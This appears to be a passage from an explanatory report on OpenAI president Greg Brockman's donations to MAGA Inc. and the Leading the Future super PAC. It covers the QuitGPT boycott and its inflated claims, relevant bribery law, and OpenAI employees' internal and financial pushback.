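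The relief was brief. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that by late June executives who had backed Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised restrictions worse than anything Biden had proposed. Some were even nostalgic for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). A watchdog group later sued for records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for the most advanced models, according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November the department closed a loophole in its chip export rules after a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. That rule matters more to chipmakers than to OpenAI.

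By September the two sides had partly switched positions. Hallas (2026) reports in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* that Trump was dismissing worries about AI as fearmongering while industry leaders and members of Congress pressed for guardrails. The industry still had influence, however. Constantin (2026) writes in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that both models for an AI regulator then under discussion in Washington would have put industry in charge, and that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had reportedly called Trump about the proposal.

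This record suggests a president who listens to technology executives and sometimes does what they ask. It is hard to reconcile with a simple purchase of policy. Zuckerberg does not appear in Public Citizen's table of large technology donors to Trump and Republican committees, though Meta gave $1 million to the inauguration, so an executive can evidently get a phone call with Trump without giving as much as the Brockmans did.

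### Access, gratitude and bribery

Critics often treat three different claims about what the money did as one. One is that it bought access. Proving this would require calendars, call logs or invitation lists showing that Brockman got meetings because he had donated. He was already visiting the White House before September, so his invitations after that prove little. But access may be what many donors want most. Masnick (2026) argues this about Andreessen and Horowitz in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, noting that they complained at length in 2024 that Biden would not meet them.

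The gift may instead have been a thank-you. In support of this, the Action Plan was already public when the Brockmans gave the money, and Greg Brockman had praised the administration's embrace of AI eight days earlier. Gratitude does not rule out hope of further favours.

Federal bribery law makes it a crime to corruptly offer or give a public official something of value to influence an official act. The payment can go to someone else, so routing it through a super PAC is no defence. But the courts are wary of treating political donations as bribes. In *McCormick v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a campaign contribution amounts to extortion by an official only if the official explicitly promises to do something in return. In *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), it held that arranging a meeting or hosting an event is not by itself an official act. In *Citizens United v.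 FEC* (2010), the decision that led to super PACs, it said that ingratiation and access are not corruption.

Signing an executive order is an official act, so a bribery case would depend on whether Trump agreed to sign it in return for the money. Prosecutors would need evidence of a deal, such as messages or a witness, and none is public. They would also face the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling on presidential immunity, which protects a president from prosecution for many official acts and limits the evidence prosecutors can use, but does not give a donor immunity.

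The ban on donations by federal contractors does not help critics either, because the FEC's rules let a corporate contractor's officers, employees and shareholders give their own money. OpenAI has been a contractor since at least June 2025, when the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, so the company itself could not legally have given to MAGA Inc. The Brockmans' gift would have been illegal if OpenAI had supplied or repaid the money, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

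No complaint or congressional inquiry about the Brockmans' gift has surfaced. The FEC keeps complaints confidential until it closes a case, so an unpublicised one could exist. In the most closely related public complaint, Campaign Legal Center accuses Think Big and American Mission, affiliates of Leading the Future, of hiding their spending behind shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). In Congress, Senate Democrats have demanded a full accounting from Freedom 250, Trump's organisation for the country's 250th anniversary, over an alleged "pay-to-play" scheme for corporate donors, according to Raw Story's *'Bribery' accusations fly as senators home in on Trump's 250th birthday fund* (2026).

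## How did the public and OpenAI's staff respond?

Members of the public boycotted ChatGPT in response to the MAGA Inc. donation. OpenAI's staff organised mainly against the couple's other donation, to Leading the Future. In June 2026, Greg Brockman told staff he had no plans to give that group more money. No similar statement from him about MAGA Inc. has surfaced.

### QuitGPT

A loose coalition of activists and digital organisers started QuitGPT after the gift became public, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*. "The spark was really the Greg Brockman donation," an organiser said in the interview *Raving Against the Machine*. The organisers treated the couple's gift as OpenAI's own and thought it should have been a huge story, because a company that began as a nonprofit with a mission to serve humanity was now, in their words, "funding MAGA".

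The gift had been public for more than three weeks when federal officers killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis. His death revived online discussion of the donation, according to *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor*, a Verge article from late January. QuitGPT linked his death to the donation through Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which uses a résumé-screening tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A Department of Homeland Security inventory confirms that ICE uses the tool, according to Particle.news' *QuitGPT Pushes ChatGPT Cancellations Over Brockman Donation to Trump PAC*. Résumé screening connects OpenAI only remotely to the shootings, but QuitGPT's complaint did concern the company's product as well as its president's donation.

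The QuitGPT campaign asked people to stop using ChatGPT, cancel paid subscriptions and spread the word, and it recommended rivals such as Gemini and Claude. Its organisers chose OpenAI partly because they thought it was vulnerable. They argued that ChatGPT was losing market share, that its users were young and progressive, and that OpenAI was losing three times what it earned. They hoped that making an example of one company would make other chief executives think twice about working with Trump.

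After OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon, the boycott campaign emphasized that most. A forum copy of its pitch, *QuitGPT*, has the headline "ChatGPT takes Trump's killer robot deal", though the text still begins with the Brockmans' $25 million. People who joined in March may therefore have been angry mainly about the military deal, so it is hard to say how much of the boycott was a response to the donation.

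The organisers later turned their attention to the super PAC Leading the Future. Their *Bleeding the Future* campaign says more than 50 grassroots groups have joined it in asking politicians to refuse the super PAC's money. It also says that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC, but the donors it names are individuals: Brockman, Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir.

### How many people quit?

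A campaign to boycott OpenAI claimed 700,000 commitments on its website in February 2026, while its organisers reported a little over 17,000 sign-ups, according to Particle.news. The outlet noted that there was no independent proof of mass cancellations, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people cancelled. An Instagram post about the boycott drew roughly 36 million views.

Futurism reported that the campaign had more than 700,000 supporters and that people could take part by quitting, ending a paid subscription or just telling others about the boycott. The larger figure therefore doesn't measure cancellations. It could include people who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT, people who had never paid for it, and people who sincerely pledged to cancel but never did.

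Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes users cancelling the $20-a-month Plus plan and calling the donation the last straw. These accounts don't show how many users did this.

OpenAI would have lost about $168 million a year if all 700,000 supporters had cancelled a Plus subscription, or about $4 million if only the 17,000 had. The actual loss could be even lower.

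The campaign's later claims are larger and no better supported. QuitGPT now says it "inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT", while Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026), updated in mid-November, still reported 700,000 pledges. A fall in ChatGPT's market share would not prove QuitGPT's claim either, because people also switch when a rival's product improves, and QuitGPT tells them that many users find Gemini and Claude better. Better evidence would be OpenAI's cancellation records, or card-payment data showing a jump in cancellations when the campaign began growing quickly.

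### Did OpenAI give Trump 26 times more than its rivals?

QuitGPT's best-known claim is that OpenAI gave Trump 26 times more than any other major AI company. QuitGPT reached that number by adding the Brockmans' $25 million to the $1 million Sam Altman gave Trump's inaugural fund. A ratio of 26 implies that the next-largest donor gave $1 million, the amount Meta gave to the inauguration.

That compares executives' personal gifts at OpenAI with a corporate gift at Meta. Counting only company money, OpenAI appears to have given less than Meta. OpenAI's June statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), says the company has not donated to super PACs, candidates or campaigns.

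If executives' gifts are counted for every company, the claim holds only if it excludes xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, or the donations of xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Musk gave MAGA Inc. $5 million in June 2025, which by itself cuts the ratio to about five. He had also spent more than $250 million in 2024 helping to elect Trump, roughly ten times what the Brockmans and Altman gave together.

OpenAI's other leaders gave far less. Gizmodo found that only a handful of them made political contributions in 2025, mostly of a few thousand dollars and to both parties. Altman's largest were $7,000 to a fund for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to the Democratic Party of Virginia. QuitGPT could have accurately said that OpenAI's president and his wife were among Trump's largest donors of 2025, which is damaging enough for a company that says it works for everyone.

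### What OpenAI's staff objected to

OpenAI's staff were discussing the donation by January 2026, when Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research, posted about it publicly. The following month, WIRED quoted a researcher anonymously. *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* reported that several employees had also joined workers from across the technology industry in signing a letter that called on their chief executives to act after the Minneapolis shootings.

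The more organised complaints concerned Leading the Future. Many of the employees who spoke up work on AI safety, and their own president was paying for a campaign against politicians who wanted to pass AI safety laws. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan summarises, employees criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation.

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had tried to separate the company from the money in a memo to staff. He wrote that OpenAI itself was not giving to super PACs, and he acknowledged Leading the Future and its donors, according to Egypt Independent. Employees still pressed him to clarify the company's relationship with the group at a tense meeting in May, one of them told Transformer for its article *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

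Lehane's assurance was awkward because he had been consulted when the super PAC, Leading the Future, was being set up. Transformer also reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when asked. Lehane has said that he is no longer involved and that he advised Brockman on his political spending only "in a very general way". It is unclear whether that advice covered the gift to MAGA Inc.

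### The June statement and Brockman's message

On 1 June Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave employees a preview of a blog post on the subject, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. OpenAI published the post the same day, writing that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI or represents our company's views". It added that the Brockmans had supported Leading the Future in a personal capacity, and that the company neither directed the group nor had "visibility into their operations".

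The post named Leading the Future but did not mention MAGA Inc. Its general rule that employees who donate speak only for themselves covers both donations. OpenAI also criticised "astroturfing", or disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one, which in context was aimed at Leading the Future. It did not similarly criticise MAGA Inc., the president's super PAC.

Some staff were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, welcomed the statement and added that he disliked "a lot of things I've heard about LTF". Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said employees could now show the post to congressional staff.

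Outside OpenAI, the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accused the company of "outright lies" about its role in creating the super PAC. Transformer raised a more specific objection, based on statements by Nathan Leamer, who runs Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI. Leamer had written to the publication on 3 May that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them". He later wrote that "the corporate funders all have a say", though they dealt with the super PAC's leaders and not with him.

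Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any part of the network. OpenAI also said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for its president. He has said that the super PAC funds his group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it indirectly. This explanation would mean that OpenAI did not lie about its funding, but also that a senior figure in the network thought of Brockman's personal money as OpenAI's, a confusion the company was trying to end.

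On 11 June, ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff on Slack, "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company." The New York Times obtained the message, which Stan quotes. Brockman called LTF a distraction for people at OpenAI and said that he and Anna had given $25 million and "have no plans to donate more at this time". He never announced this publicly, and the Times first reported it on 30 September.

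Brockman expressed regret for the donation's effect on his colleagues, but not for the donation itself, and his phrase "at this time" allows for another gift. The message as reported does not mention MAGA Inc., so headlines about him backing down do not mean he has turned away from Trump.

### Why did the second $25 million never arrive?

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that favours stronger AI regulation, credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, and the title of Lovely's article also credits the employees. The other explanation is that Brockman had become uneasy about what Leading the Future was doing, particularly its campaign against Alex Bores.

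Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that imposes safety and reporting requirements on the largest AI developers. Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million opposing his run for Congress in New York's 12th district, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). Groups that favoured AI safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him. He narrowly lost the primary to Micah Lasher in June.

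Outside groups spent more than twice as much for Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, although critics sometimes say AI money bought the race. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, gives a lower total of $21.3 million because it counts only Leading the Future and its main rival network, Public First. That was about two fifths of the two networks' spending on primaries. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

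Brockman's remark in May that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions fits the second explanation, and the timing partly fits it too. In February, Leading the Future told the Times that the couple's second payment would come in the first quarter of 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz paid theirs that month, but the Brockmans had not paid by the end of March. Their payment was late before the tense May meeting and the June statement, so something else must have held it up, perhaps earlier complaints from staff, Brockman's own doubts or an ordinary delay.

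Staff pressure better explains what Greg Brockman did in June. He addressed his message to employees and said he acted because of the trouble the super PAC was causing them. Both explanations could be true, because if he already disliked some of the group's advertisements, he would have found it easier to give way to colleagues who disliked them more.

The employees had unusual leverage because top AI researchers are scarce and can easily find work elsewhere, as *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) points out. One OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep these researchers. Researchers also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting state AI bills towards supporting some of them. OpenAI disputes how much this mattered. "We have a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing," a spokesperson told Curi, adding that the speed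 of the technology's advance ultimately drives the company's policy.

On 1 October, the day after the Times published Brockman's message, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi presents the firings as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI will accept, but reports no link between them and the leaked messages.

Leading the Future had changed its position months earlier, around the time of OpenAI's June statement. It endorsed the RAISE Act after spending millions against the man who co-wrote it, and Build American AI endorsed an Illinois safety bill, SB 315, shortly after OpenAI did. Transformer notes that these shifts matched OpenAI's. Leading the Future was still waiting for $25 million from OpenAI's president, so it had an obvious reason to move toward his company's position, though it may also have been adjusting to laws it could no longer stop.

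According to Bot Mutiny, by 26 October the group had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and still reported $34 million in cash across its network, even without the missing money.

### The $50 million figure

The Brockmans pledged $50 million to Leading the Future but gave it $25 million, with $12.5 million from each spouse. Some accounts wrongly credit them with giving the full pledge, an easy mistake while the second half still seemed to be coming. Mission Local reports that the couple gave $50 million in all, but that total includes the $25 million gift to MAGA Inc. Counting the full pledge would bring the total to $75 million, overstating the two donations by half.

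### The employees' own donations

In July WIRED reported that seven current OpenAI employees had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a group created partly to counter Leading the Future. Most of it, $200,000, came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe gave $5,000 each, according to Fearn, and the group said at least three more employees would appear in later filings.

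Cerón Uribe gave another $200,000 to Dream NYC, a super PAC supporting Bores, and smaller sums to three candidates, for a total of at least $428,000. He told WIRED that years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable. He called donating an "easy" decision because Guardrails Alliance was pushing back against Brockman and other technology billionaires.

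Others gave directly to candidates. People who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 to Bores and two other congressional candidates, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel. Transformer's tracker of FEC data lists several who gave $7,000 to a single campaign, including Wolfe, Steele, Wu and Leo Gao. These smaller gifts are better evidence of widespread concern among staff than the Guardrails Alliance total, because they do not depend on one large donor.

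Guardrails Alliance had raised about $742,000 by the end of June, more than a quarter of it from Cerón Uribe and Wu. Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.8 million, about a hundred times as much.

Before WIRED's story appeared, Brockman had told staff that he did not plan to give Leading the Future more money. The public did not know this, so the donations looked like an open fight with an OpenAI president who was still funding the other side. Sneha Revanur, who runs the AI policy group Encode, interpreted them more kindly, telling Fearn that OpenAI's employees evidently felt free to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

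Bruce Freed, president of the Center for Political Accountability, which wants companies to disclose more of their political spending, told Fearn that executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company". He said boards should weigh the damage to a company's reputation when those gifts overlap with its business. The money was legally personal, as OpenAI says, but the boycott's organisers held the company responsible for the gift to MAGA Inc., and some OpenAI researchers did the same with the gift to Leading the Future.
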